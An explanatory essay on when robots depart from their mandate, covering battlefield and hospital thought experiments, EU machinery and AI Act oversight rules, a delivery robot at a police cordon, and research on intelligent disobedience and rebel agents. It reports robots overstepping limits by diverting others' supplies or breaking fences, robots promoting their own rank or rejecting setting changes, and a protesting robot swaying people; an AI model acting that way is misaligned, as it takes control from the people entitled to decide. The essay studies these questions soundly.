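# Robots that act outside their mandate to help or harm, and who may authorise it

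## What it means for a robot to act outside its mandate

Robots that work among people work within limits. The manufacturer builds the robot for certain uses, the organisation that runs the site adds its own rules, and somebody gives the robot a task. The robot may still meet a situation that none of them foresaw, in which leaving the task, breaking a rule or using supplies meant for someone else would protect or hurt a person. Whether anyone should build a robot that can do this is a separate question from who could give it permission.

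*Artificial Intelligence and Robot Responsibilities* (Ashrafian, 2014) begins with an invented war in which two nations use robots to fight over a border. The stronger side has a chance to seize land that could win it the war and would probably end the fighting. Its leading robot battalion clears away the enemy's combat robots, as the battle plan requires. A group of local children then attacks the battalion with projectiles. The robots do not fight back, because their rules forbid combat with civilians. Some of the children are seriously injured during the attack, and the robots stop to treat them, each using its own resources. Meanwhile, their side loses its hold on the land, and the war continues.

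The robots used both resources and time to treat the children. Ashrafian does not itemise the resources, but an army could presumably replace them. The time mattered more, because the delay lost the army the ground. Ashrafian asks whether the robots should have helped even if this meant a longer or a lost war, "with possibly many more deaths from both warring sides". The dead may therefore include soldiers and civilians in both countries, perhaps some of them children, who would have lived had the fighting stopped that week. None of them had agreed to this risk. In the story, the robots consult no commander, and no government has decided beforehand how much military advantage to give up for a wounded child.

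The trade was also less certain than the ending makes it look. When the robots stopped, the children had already been injured, but the end of the war was likely, not certain. Critics of the robots therefore have to rely on a forecast, though defenders have to admit it was a good one.

Ashrafian mainly asks whether robots can themselves bear moral responsibility, so he imagines machines with reason, feeling and free will. The tally of losses would be the same if the robots had no inner life.

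### The delivery robot and the visitor

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale in a hospital corridor. A delivery robot is taking two doses of a scarce antidote, in a locked drawer, from the pharmacy to restock a ward. On the way it comes upon a visitor lying unresponsive on the floor, with no staff in sight.

The robot can drive on and finish the delivery, call a clinician and wait beside the visitor, or unlock the drawer and give the visitor a dose.

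As on the battlefield, the robot is carrying something useful that other people set aside for another purpose. Giving the dose would use half of its supply and take some minutes. This could harm a patient who is on the ward or has not yet arrived, and who knows nothing of what is happening in the corridor. Nobody has agreed to this trade-off, including the visitor, who is unconscious and may have collapsed from something the antidote does not treat.

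### Mandate and departure

A robot's mandate is everything it has permission to do from those entitled to give that permission. Its three layers are the manufacturer's intended use, the site's rules and the current task. The deployer, here the hospital, is the organisation that puts the robot to work and sets the site's rules. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the robot at the time.

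It can be hard to say who the operator is. It could be the nurse who summons the robot and sends it off. But Aethon's product page, *ZenaRx Pharmacy Delivery Robot*, advertises a command centre whose staff watch every robot around the clock and fix problems before the pharmacy notices them. The person best placed to see the collapsed visitor through such a robot's camera might work for the manufacturer, far from the hospital, and have no authority there to decide about medicines.

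A departure is any deliberate act or omission by a robot that its mandate does not cover. "Deliberate" here means that the robot's control system selected the behaviour over some alternative, in response to the situation as the system represented it, and does not imply consciousness.

Under this definition, the three options in the corridor differ in whether and how far they depart from the mandate. Driving on is what the task calls for, and it stays inside the mandate unless the hospital requires robots to report a person in distress, in which case it is a departure by omission. Calling and waiting is inside the mandate if the hospital has provided for it. Otherwise the robot is leaving its task without permission, though only for a while and without using anything up. Giving the dose breaches all three layers, because the robot opens a drawer that the site's rules reserve for staff, diverts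 stock that its task assigned to the ward, and administers a medicine when its maker supplied the robot to carry medicines.

Because the definition depends on permission, nobody can tell that a robot has acted outside its mandate just by watching it. Ashrafian's variant of the war story illustrates this, though he wrote it to test whether an agent that could not have done otherwise can still be responsible. In it, a programmer wants "Robot A" to look after local people during the fighting, and fits an implant that would override any decision to neglect them. Robot A then helps the injured children of its own accord, and the implant never switches on. If the army shares the programmer's aim and has made it part of the robot's orders, treating the children is within the mandate, even though the robot behaves exactly as it would if it were defying its orders. If the programmer acted alone, the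 matter is less clear, because building a wish into a machine does not by itself amount to permission from those entitled to give it.

### Malfunction, misuse and surprise

Several other things can look like a departure from the mandate. Suppose the drawer's latch fails as the robot brakes, the drawer slides open beside the visitor, and a passing off-duty nurse gives the visitor a dose from it. The fault may have saved the visitor's life, but it is a malfunction because the robot did not choose to open the drawer. The hospital should respond by repairing the robot.

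When someone misuses a robot, that person acts outside their permissions, not the robot. If a thief holds a stolen badge to the robot's detector and empties the drawer, the robot has still acted within its mandate, because it is permitted to open for a valid badge.

An incident can be both a malfunction and a departure from the mandate when a fault comes before a choice. If a dirty lens makes a sleeping man look like a collapsed one, and the robot gives him a dose, the camera has malfunctioned and the robot has also departed from its mandate. An investigator would need to consider both, because cleaning the lens would not explain why the robot was able to give a dose at all.

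A robot can also surprise people while staying within its mandate. UNC Health Care's *The TUG robots are coming* (2018), a guide to a delivery robot called the TUG, tells hospital staff to keep certain areas clear so that the robots can stop there in an emergency. A nurse who sees a TUG pull over with her patient's medicine on board might think it has stopped doing its job, but the hospital planned for such stops. A robot can also improvise within its mandate. Diligent Robotics (2026), which makes the hospital robot Moxi, says the new version can resolve more unusual situations by itself and so keep deliveries moving. If the robot takes a detour that no programmer specified, it is still making a delivery, which is what the hospital permitted.

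### Protective and harmful at once

A protective action is one meant to prevent or reduce harm to a person, whether or not it succeeds. For a robot, this means that the control system selected the action for that purpose. An action is harmful if it causes harm, whatever its purpose, so the same action can be both protective and harmful. Each of the two invented cases contains an example.

On the battlefield, treating the children is protective and may well have succeeded, but it harms whoever dies in the extra months of war. In the corridor, giving the dose is protective towards the visitor, but it harms a patient on the ward who needs the antidote after the stock has run out. The harm to the patient depends on the antidote being scarce, meaning that the stock is too small to meet all likely need before it is replenished. If the cupboard upstairs were full, the robot would still have broken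 the rules about who opens drawers and who gives medicines, but the ward would have lost very little.

The robot can also harm the person it is trying to help, if the antidote is the wrong drug for whatever caused the collapse. Many conceivable departures from a mandate protect nobody. For example, a robot might push past a patient on crutches to make up lost time on its own task, even though the hospital's rules require it to give way.

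### What hospital robots do in 2026

The robot in the corridor case is based on machines that hospitals already use. Figures on their use come mostly from the makers and the hospitals' own authorities. Diligent Robotics (2025) counted more than 300,000 pharmacy deliveries by Moxi up to July 2025, with over 900 a month at the busiest sites. The company began to roll out Moxi's second version in August 2026, after five years of operation in more than 25 hospitals. In Moscow, city officials quoted in RTVI's *Роботы-доставщики пришли на помощь персоналу московских больниц* reported that six robots in two hospitals made over 4,500 deliveries in the first three months of a pilot. Most were for laboratories, and 1,170 were on pharmacy routes.

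At St. Joseph's Children's Hospital in Tampa, a robot that looks like a family's dog carries potent drugs from the main pharmacy to a day unit, including chemotherapy and immunoglobulin, an antibody treatment. Tampa Bay 28 reported that these drugs cannot go through the hospital's tube system because they must not be shaken. The pharmacy used to send a person, often only once there was a batch to deliver, so some children waited longer for treatment. The robot now brings the drugs to the nursing staff, who stay with the patients.

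Staff normally hand items to the robot and collect them from it. At Elmhurst Hospital near Chicago, according to Medical Xpress (2022), a nurse summons Moxi through a tablet app, holds a badge to a detector on the robot's body to open a drawer, and puts the item in. A second badge unlocks the drawer at the destination. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas that also uses Moxi, says that patients and visitors cannot open the locked drawers. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots at Winter Haven* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for another make of robot, with lockable bins that authorised users load after swiping a badge. The company calls the work "non-clinical logistics", which fairly describes the robot's mandate.

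A few machines come closer to the patient or to the drug. Nurabot, a two-armed robot that the electronics company Foxconn developed for hospitals in Taiwan, has brought wound-care kits and health leaflets to the bedside and can carry some of the medicines on night shifts, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI機器人護理師走入病房 掀醫療革命*. *Robots automate behind-the-scenes pharmacy work, ease pharmacists' burden* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports on a visit to a Beijing hospital where three robotic arms mix intravenous drugs behind glass after a pharmacist has loaded the vials and started the job on a screen. In December 2026, the medical technology company BD announced a demonstration with Diligent of what robots might one day do in pharmacies (BD, 2026). In one of the concepts, Moxi takes a patient's own medicines to a clinician or "just outside the patient room". No robot in these examples gives the medicine to the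 patient.

Emergencies are barely part of the delivery robots' purpose. UNC Health Care's 2018 instructions tell staff to press the red button and push the TUG aside in an emergency, and explain that the robots count as carts under fire and safety codes. This early guidance treats a delivery robot in an emergency as an obstacle, although newer robots perceive far more of their surroundings.

The antidote story is therefore partly hypothetical. Its first half is ordinary, with an unescorted robot carrying medicine in a locked drawer through a corridor that visitors use. The robot may also have an arm and credentials. According to GV Health News' *Robots help move things around at Rochester General and Unity hospital*, Moxi opens doors with its arm and uses a built-in employee badge to get through restricted ones.

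The robot's next action is invented. Makers advertise sensors and software that steer a robot safely around people, doors and carts, but recognising that a person on the floor is ill is much harder, and working out whether this antidote is the right treatment is harder still. The robot's own badge opens doors, but its drawers need a staff member's badge. Letting the software release the latch would probably take little engineering but a much larger change to the hospital's rules. Giving the dose would take skill as well as a correct diagnosis, and an arm that can press a door plate may not be able to handle a syringe. The scenario also assumes that the antidote is scarce. Of the three options, driving on needs nothing new, and calling for help needs little, because some makers already employ people to watch their robots at every hour. Those people are there to rescue deliveries, however,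 so the hospital would have to arrange in advance for them to pass on an alarm about a visitor.

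## Who sets a robot's limits and who may change them

A hospital can decide by itself that its delivery robots should raise an alarm when someone is lying on the floor, but not that they should give injections, because it shares control of the robots' mandate with their maker and the law. The hospital adds its own rules to the limits set by the maker and the law, and the nurse who sends a robot upstairs can decide only what those leave open. People lower down can usually take permission away, for instance by banning the robot from a ward or pressing its stop button, but adding permission usually takes someone higher up.

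### The maker's intended use

The manufacturer decides what the machine is for before anyone buys it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the manufacturer to assess the product's risks, including those from software updates the manufacturer already foresees and from any intended change in behaviour as the machine learns. The instructions must describe the intended use and take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse. If nurses are likely to hang drip bags on the robot's arm, the manufacturer must take account of that even though it never meant the arm for that purpose.

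The maker can widen the intended use by assessing and documenting a new function. The hospital can narrow it freely, for example by buying a robot with an arm and forbidding staff to use the arm near patients. The hospital can also widen it, but may then have to take over part of the maker's job. A physical or software change that the maker did not plan is a "substantial modification" if it creates a hazard or raises a risk and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the safety requirements. This would probably apply to a hospital whose engineers let the software release the drawer and hold out a syringe.

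If the hospital orders the robot to give the dose without doing the assessment, the order does not override the maker's limits. Giving the dose is still outside the robot's mandate, no matter how senior the person who ordered it.

### Machines that learn, and the "defined task"

The European Union rule most directly relevant to the antidote case is in Annex III, section 1.2.1, of the Machinery Regulation. It covers control systems for machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work at varying levels of autonomy. Makers must design these systems so that they do not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The rule does not apply yet. EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date in its explanation of how this summer's changes to EU law affect machinery.

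Section 1.2.1 has no exception for emergencies, so whether it forbids a rescue depends on what "defined" covers. On one reading, it forbids only rescues that the maker has not defined. A maker could include in the robot's task stopping beside a collapsed person, calling the emergency team and waiting, and could assess the risks of doing so. A robot that later did this would be performing its defined task, even though nobody had planned that particular rescue. But if a robot's learned behaviour led it to open the drawer and give a dose, it would be going beyond its task, and the design that allowed this would breach the rule even if the visitor lived.

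It is less clear how broadly a maker may define a task, and no court has yet decided. A definition such as "deliver goods and help anyone in danger" would cover almost everything, but it would leave an assessor with nothing to test. The regulation's preamble describes a machine's specific application as the "well-defined operations for which the product is designed", which suggests narrower definitions. It also allows for machines that learn new actions while they work on defined tasks. A robot could therefore learn a new way round a trolley, but that reasoning would not extend to a new purpose.

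The robot's movement space is a separate limit. The visitor is lying in a corridor that the robot already uses. If they had collapsed in a plant room outside that space, the robot would not have been entitled to go in, even to carry out a well-defined rescue.

The rule also leaves out machines whose behaviour does not evolve, and it is debatable whether it covers a robot whose maker trained it once and froze the software before sale. Other requirements in the same section of the European law apply more widely. Makers must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. A machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may keep it from stopping once someone has given the command to stop. Stop controls take priority over start controls.

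### Human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act works in much the same way. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A supervisor watching through the camera could use these powers to prevent the robot from giving the antidote. But Article 14 does not entitle the supervisor to approve the dose, which depends on medical orders and standing authorisations.

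In July 2026 the EU changed how Article 14 of the AI Act applies to robots. The Act had been due to apply its high-risk requirements directly to machinery containing AI, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended that direct application. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

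The online commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, see a two-year gap in protection. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes and keeps no record that would show the driver why. Makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They are right about the gap, but relocating the protection for machinery is only part of the reason for it. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products to August 2028.

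The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and four further articles. It does not have to carry over Article 26, which obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. This omission matters for hospitals because a maker can fit a stop button, but only the hospital can authorise a porter to press it while the robot is carrying a consultant's order.

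### The hospital, the nurse and the stranger

The hospital can widen the robot's mandate on its own, within the limits of the law and the robot's intended use. For example, it can tell the robot to wait beside a collapsed person or let it enter a new wing. The nurse operating the robot can choose a destination or cancel a trip, but she cannot permit what the hospital forbids, such as entering a ward it has closed to the robot. However, if she sees the robot about to hit someone, her command to stop should prevail even if the hospital wants the delivery to continue.

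Patients and passers-by can ask the robot for things, but their requests count only as far as the hospital has provided for them. If a man on crutches asks the robot to move aside, it should, because the hospital's rules already require it. If he asks for the contents of the drawer, his request doesn't give the robot permission to hand them over. A patient can always limit what happens to her own body by refusing a medicine the robot brings, but the unconscious visitor can't ask for or refuse anything.

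*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) works out how such ranks might operate in a care home. In its Caesar framework, each staff member and robot has a role, a rank and clearance for certain decisions. Only a doctor can approve a prescription. A nurse-robot can deliver medicine and adjust the dose, while a caretaker robot can only wash patients and walk with them. The vendor supplies general settings, which the home's administrator adapts.

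Each request to a robot goes through three checks. The robot first compares the content with its built-in norms, such as a ban on causing harm, and rejects an order for a dangerously large dose whoever sent it. It then consults its security, safety and privacy settings. An order to raise a dose within the permitted limits may look harmless, but the robot must still check whether the sender is cleared to change doses. Finally, it checks whether to trust the sender, based on the sender's rank and how earlier dealings with them turned out.

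The framework allows exceptions in an emergency. Suppose a procedure normally needs a senior doctor, none is available, and the patient will certainly die if nothing is done. Letting a nurse or an intern take over would breach the safety settings, so the robot's software weighs that breach against the better chance of saving the patient. The nurse or intern gains authority because nobody more senior is available. The hospital corridor case is similar, except that the robot is the only one there who could take over.

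When a request fails the checks, a robot with a fixed level of autonomy may halt until a supervisor with the right clearance arrives. A robot with adjustable autonomy can try to raise its own role, for instance from subordinate to peer, and resolve the matter itself. It can also reject a human's request to change its settings. Frasheri and colleagues include these powers partly for cases in which a superior gives unethical orders. But if a robot can promote itself whenever it judges an order unethical, the ranks constrain everyone except the robot. The home could avoid this by deciding beforehand when a robot may take a higher role and what it may then do, so the robot would be using permission it already had. In Europe, the maker would also have to reconcile self-promotion with the ban on machines changing rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations.

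In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) argues for the opposite policy with AI agents. He thinks developers should train them to leave authority over social arrangements with their users, even when other agents or devices try to redirect them. He worries that groups of agents can develop commitments beyond the tasks their users assigned, including a commitment to keep the group going. Under this policy, a robot in the care home could object or halt, but only the staff could reassign ranks. This is a drawback when the only person in charge is the one giving the bad order.

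Frasheri and colleagues worked through the care home example without simulating it. They did simulate five cars at a junction, with 800 runs for each of four scenarios, where the lights turned green for any car that announced priority. When an ordinary car lied about its status, it reached its destination sooner on average and delayed the others, including a genuine priority car. The cars accepted one another's announcements without checking them, and the simulation did not include Caesar's trust calculation, so it showed the damage that false claims of rank can do but did not test whether Caesar prevents it. A hospital robot that obeyed anyone who announced "I'm a doctor" would have the same weakness.

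### Rules for the model inside the robot

Some robots may run on general-purpose AI models, whose developers publish rules for those models. A model's rules apply to a robot only if that model controls it, and the robot's maker may use a different model or none.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Text that the model encounters in a document has no authority by itself. In the versions that OpenAI published in late 2025, a model working on someone's behalf should keep to an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, such as spending money or contacting people, and when it must pause for approval. The model should not act unilaterally outside its instructions, even to prevent harm. If a conversation suggests that someone is in danger,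 it should offer safety guidance and point to emergency services.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar order, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on the model, then users. Anthropic calls these businesses "operators", though they are closer to the deployer in the hospital case. Claude should stay within what these parties have asked and authorised it to do, and avoid high-stakes actions that they have forbidden or would forbid if asked. When it disagrees, it should raise the concern or decline to take part, rather than take drastic steps of its own. A business can restrict Claude in many ways, but by default Claude should still refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk.

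That last provision is an exception to the pattern in which each lower layer may take permission away, because it sets a minimum protection that the deployer cannot remove. In the corridor, both companies' rules support calling for help but not giving the dose. Even the call fits the rules awkwardly, because the rules on danger to life are largely written for conversations, and the visitor on the floor is not a user and has said nothing to the model. A chatbot can advise someone to ring for an ambulance in one sentence, whereas a robot that stops to summon help also delays a delivery. A hospital that wants its robot to stop despite the delay should say so in its own rules.

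### A mandate without a fresh instruction

A robot that notices the visitor has to decide what to do before anyone has told it anything. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem. The robot must decide whether to do anything now and, if so, whether to act, ask, keep watching, defer, escalate or hold back. Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from work and a burst of family messages about a school event. The warning should normally come first, but if the messages are about a child on the way to hospital, they should take priority, and the assistant might pass the warning to a colleague.

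Ferreira's theory of governed proactive agency ties such choices to a standing mandate, J_t, which the person or organisation the agent serves can revoke. If J_t is empty, nobody holds a mandate over the agent and it counts as autonomous. Otherwise it is a delegated agent and answers to the mandate holder. The mandate and other constraints determine which behaviours are permitted. The agent's reading of the situation helps it choose among these behaviours but does not add to them, however urgent the situation seems. If raising an alarm is permitted but giving the antidote is not, the robot should raise the alarm.

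The theory also separates the power to stop an agent from the power to direct it. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The principal is whoever the agent acts for, and the delegator is whoever assigns it a particular task. If a hospital leases its robot, the leasing company may be the owner, the hospital the principal and the nurse the delegator. A technician at the company could then switch the robot off but would have no right to give away the hospital's antidote.

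The visitor holds none of these roles. Ferreira designed the theory mainly for assistants that stay close to one person and estimate that person's condition. A hospital robot's principal is an organisation, so the robot takes a stranger's collapse into account only if the hospital's standing commitments include the safety of people in its corridors. Ferreira reports no experiments. The permitted set does not determine where the hospital should set the limit, but it does require the hospital to set one before the robot meets the visitor.

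### The robot at the police perimeter

A case in Arizona in June 2026 shows what can happen when an order comes from someone outside the layers that a company has planned for. Dot is a delivery robot that the food delivery company DoorDash designed for roads, cycle lanes and pavements, according to CBS News' *DoorDash unleashes fleet of delivery bots, called Dots, onto streets of Phoenix*. On 15 June, a police tactical team in Chandler, near Phoenix, was dealing with a possible weapons incident when a Dot approached with a food order. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) reported that officers had used flash-bang explosives on the window of a house. The officers ordered the robot to turn around.

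Accounts of the robot's movements differ. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, which drew on local television, reported that it kept heading for the restricted area, while Geo News (2026) reported that it drove through the scene. With no operator present, the police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to take the robot away. In a statement quoted by the legal writer Moritz, the company said that the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!* reported that the company also said it was still investigating. The robot may have approached first and then stopped.

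DoorDash both designed and deployed the robot, and by its own account, stopping was within the limits it had set. The robot's task had not changed either. The company's arrangements gave the officers no control over the robot, but police can ordinarily keep people and vehicles out of a dangerous area. If the officers had that power here, their order withdrew the robot's permission to be there, and DoorDash could not have restored that permission by insisting on the delivery. In that case, staying was outside the mandate even though it matched the company's design.

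If the control system chose to wait when it could have turned back, that would also have been a departure by omission, although one that protected nobody. Geo News wrote that the robot "refused" to leave, but none of the reports establishes that it registered the order.

The case also suggests that stopping is not always the safe way to limit what a robot does. The officers wanted this one to move, and a stationary robot was still in their way. But a robot that turned round for anyone who shouted at it would be easy to steal or send into traffic. DoorDash could give police a verified way to command its robots, or a line to a remote operator who can move them at once. Either would have to be in place before the robot met a police cordon.

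A suitable rule works only if the robot follows it. In 2022, a Serve Robotics food delivery robot drove under police tape at a Hollywood high school where police suspected a shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. Serve told Motherboard that its standard procedure was to reroute rather than cross barrier tape.

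## Refusing an order, interrupting a task and acting unasked

The police officers in Chandler gave the delivery robot an order that it did not follow. Nobody gives the robot in the hospital corridor an order about the visitor, so it can help only by acting unasked. Most research on disobedient robots is about orders, and only part of it applies to a robot that has none.

### Four kinds of departure

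A robot refuses an order when it does not do what someone has told it to do. For example, a delivery robot may stay where it is when a porter tells it to drive on while a toddler is sitting in front of its wheels. A robot interrupts a task when it breaks off something it has already begun, for example by pulling over beside the collapsed visitor with the ward's delivery still on board. It acts unasked when it starts something nobody ordered, such as calling the emergency team. It can also act unasked with someone else's property, meaning things that other people own or have set aside for another use, as when it gives the visitor a dose of the ward's antidote. Any of these acts is a departure only if the robot's mandate does not cover it.

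Refusing an order, interrupting a task and acting unasked seem to require increasing authority, in that order. A robot that refuses leaves things as they were, and the person can look for another way to get the job done. Interrupting a task makes someone wait. Acting unasked brings about something no person chose, and if the robot uses someone else's property, it also burdens a third party.

Refusing an order, interrupting a task and acting unasked often don't rank in that order of seriousness. Suppose a doctor kneeling beside the visitor recognises the poisoning, holds a badge to the robot's detector and tells it to open the drawer. If the robot refuses because its task assigned the stock to the ward, the visitor may die as a result. Calling the emergency team unasked would have taken a few minutes of a few people's time. An interruption can also be worse than either, as when a surgical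 robot stops halfway through closing an artery. Covering the visitor with a blanket from a linen trolley uses someone else's property, but a hospital would probably sooner allow that than let the robot roll the visitor over, which uses nobody's property but could worsen an injured neck.

The kind of order also matters. People can still overrule a robot that refuses to move, or do the job themselves, but a robot that refuses to stop takes control away from them, which European machinery law does not allow.

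The ranking shows roughly how far a robot goes beyond what people have chosen for it. It is a poor guide to how much harm an act may do and whether anyone can undo it, both of which a hospital needs to know when writing rules for its robots.

### The guide dog and the five steps

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a handler who tells them to step out in front of a car. Roboticists have borrowed the trainers' term for this, intelligent disobedience, which means overriding an instruction to prevent harm. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) extends the idea slightly, to cases where the user is not in immediate danger. In its examples, a wheelchair brakes on a congested road while its user keeps pressing the accelerator, and a smart cane steers its user away from a blocked route.

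Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes the five steps that she and Stone proposed for a robot that may override commands. The robot needs global objectives, which are standing goals such as keeping its handler safe. It also has to work out its local objectives, which are what the handler wants at the moment. Through plan recognition, it works out how the handler means to achieve them. It then runs a consistency check, comparing that plan with both sets of objectives. If they conflict, the robot moves to mediation, where it can suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the command.

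Plan recognition lets the robot object early. For example, a guide robot may predict that the next turn, though safe, leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage. It can then propose a different route at the turn instead of having to refuse to cross when they reach the kerb.

A guide dog that refuses to cross a road is acting within its mandate, because its trainers taught it to refuse and its handler accepted it on those terms. It disobeys one instruction with permission that people gave it earlier. Mirsky makes a similar point about machines. Replying to critics who think a machine cannot really disobey if its developers programmed the refusal, she says that it disobeys its user, not its developers. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, add that true disobedience requires some understanding of the instruction, so a robot that mishears "wait" as "straight"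 and drives off has not disobeyed anyone.

### Mirsky's scale of autonomy

Mirsky combines the five steps with a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5, adapted from the levels for self-driving vehicles. A factory arm at level 0 repeats a fixed sequence and cannot disobey, although a motor fault may look like disobedience. At level 1, a machine supports a person's work, as a grammar checker does. Her example of disobedience at this level is a checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. This is hard to reconcile with her definition of the level, which leaves the decision to the user.

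A level 2 machine handles well-defined parts of a job alone, and it disobeys by ignoring an instruction. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner will not go on when a small animal is in its path. This level also covers the guide dog at the kerb. A level 3 machine can temporarily take over from a person, as when a surgical robot detects unexpected bleeding and pauses a surgeon's suturing.

At level 4, the machine has full autonomy within set constraints, so it can disobey only by breaking one of them. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through the site's fence to move explosive materials away from a fire, and a car that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical crisis. At level 5, no constraints remain, and disobeying means rejecting the mission itself, as when a farm management system switches to a crop outside its brief.

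The antidote case resembles the examples at level 4. Nobody orders the warehouse robot to save the explosives, and it wrecks someone else's fence to do so. Mirsky wrote in 2025 that disobedience at this level was uncommon because it needs longer deliberation than the systems of the time could manage. She proposed that, in research on it, robots and people should at first share all their objectives, and designers should clearly define where a robot may act by itself and keep ultimate control over its decision thresholds. The warehouse robot fits these limits only if its designers decided beforehand that a fire justifies going through the fence. It then has standing authorisation, and the rescue is no longer outside its mandate.

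### A bag that may hold cigarettes

In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) work through the five steps with an invented resident called Mohammed. He has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him chewing gum that is already within reach. Mohammed insists on the bag.

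The robot's global objective is his physical and mental health, and its local objective is to help him relax. Its plan-recognition model contains three ways to relieve stress: gum, meditation and smoking. Since he has turned down the gum and still wants the bag, the robot infers that he plans to smoke. The consistency check gives a mixed result, because smoking could worsen his breathing but a refusal could deepen his depression. In mediation, the robot declines to fetch the bag and asks whether he would like to meditate, chew gum or talk to a nurse. If a visitor made the same request, the robot might say only that the home does not allow smoking.

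Paster and colleagues criticised their own solution. The bag might hold a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment. He might also choose smoking over better health, but the framework assumes that he and the robot have the same values. Paster and colleagues proposed testing it with simulations and a role-playing game but reported no results.

The inference about the cigarettes is the weakest part. A man who wanted his phone would insist on the bag just as firmly, and the robot takes insistence as a sign of smoking only because its model includes so few other explanations. The robot is also keeping a resident from his own belongings. The home's ban covers only smoking, so the robot could bring him the bag and remind him of the rule. Mohammed would then make the decision about his health, and the staff would enforce the ban.

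### Rebel agents and the tests for an order

Intelligent disobedience is a narrow form of what Coman and Aha (2018) call rebellion in *AI Rebel Agents*. A rebel agent can oppose the goals or plans that others assign to it, or the behaviour and attitudes of other agents. Mirsky and Stone note that a rebel agent might act for its own motives, whereas an intelligently disobedient robot acts for its handler and is designed to be able to disobey.

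*The AI Rebellion*, an earlier paper by Aha and Coman (2017), divides rebellion into four stages. The agent observes its surroundings, deliberates about whether to rebel, expresses its rebellion and then deals with the response. The paper also distinguishes reactive rebellion, in which the agent rejects someone's request, from proactive rebellion, in which it raises an objection that nobody invited. Proactive rebellion is the closest the scheme comes to acting unasked, but it includes only objections, such as warning the ward manager about a dangerous corridor, and not other uninvited acts, such as treating the visitor.

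For reactive rebellion, Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, developed a set of tests that an order must pass before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate any principle?

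The social-role test depends on who is speaking. In the software, a supervisor can set the robot ordinary goals, but only an administrator can set certain reserved ones. The final decision, about obligation and permissibility, follows this rule: obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ). The robot α adopts the goal φ if it is obliged to achieve φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. It is permitted to leave φ undone whenever φ might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

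Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated how a robot can refuse an order, using a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar found no support ahead, and it declined. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked off the edge into the person's arms. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, pointed out that the robot had put its own safety above obedience, which reverses the priority of two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

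The rule covers only the harm that obeying might do. A robot ordered to take an antidote down an icy ramp to a dying patient could refuse because it might fall, without taking into account that the patient would die without the antidote. Briggs and Scheutz presented the demonstration as a proof of concept and allowed for exceptions to their rules, so a fuller version could also cover the harm from refusing.

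A refusal can also influence people even when it isn't final. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, by Briggs and Scheutz in Scientific American, describes an experiment in which people told a robot to knock down towers of cans, including a red one it had just built. When the robot obeyed at once, everybody had it knock down the red tower. When it protested and finally made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. The group was small and little was at stake, but a delivery robot that pleaded to finish its round might delay a nurse who had a better reason to stop it than it had to continue.

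### Which refusals a user may overrule

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a robot should give reasons whenever it refuses, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not others. They sort them by the robot's reason:

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
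| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

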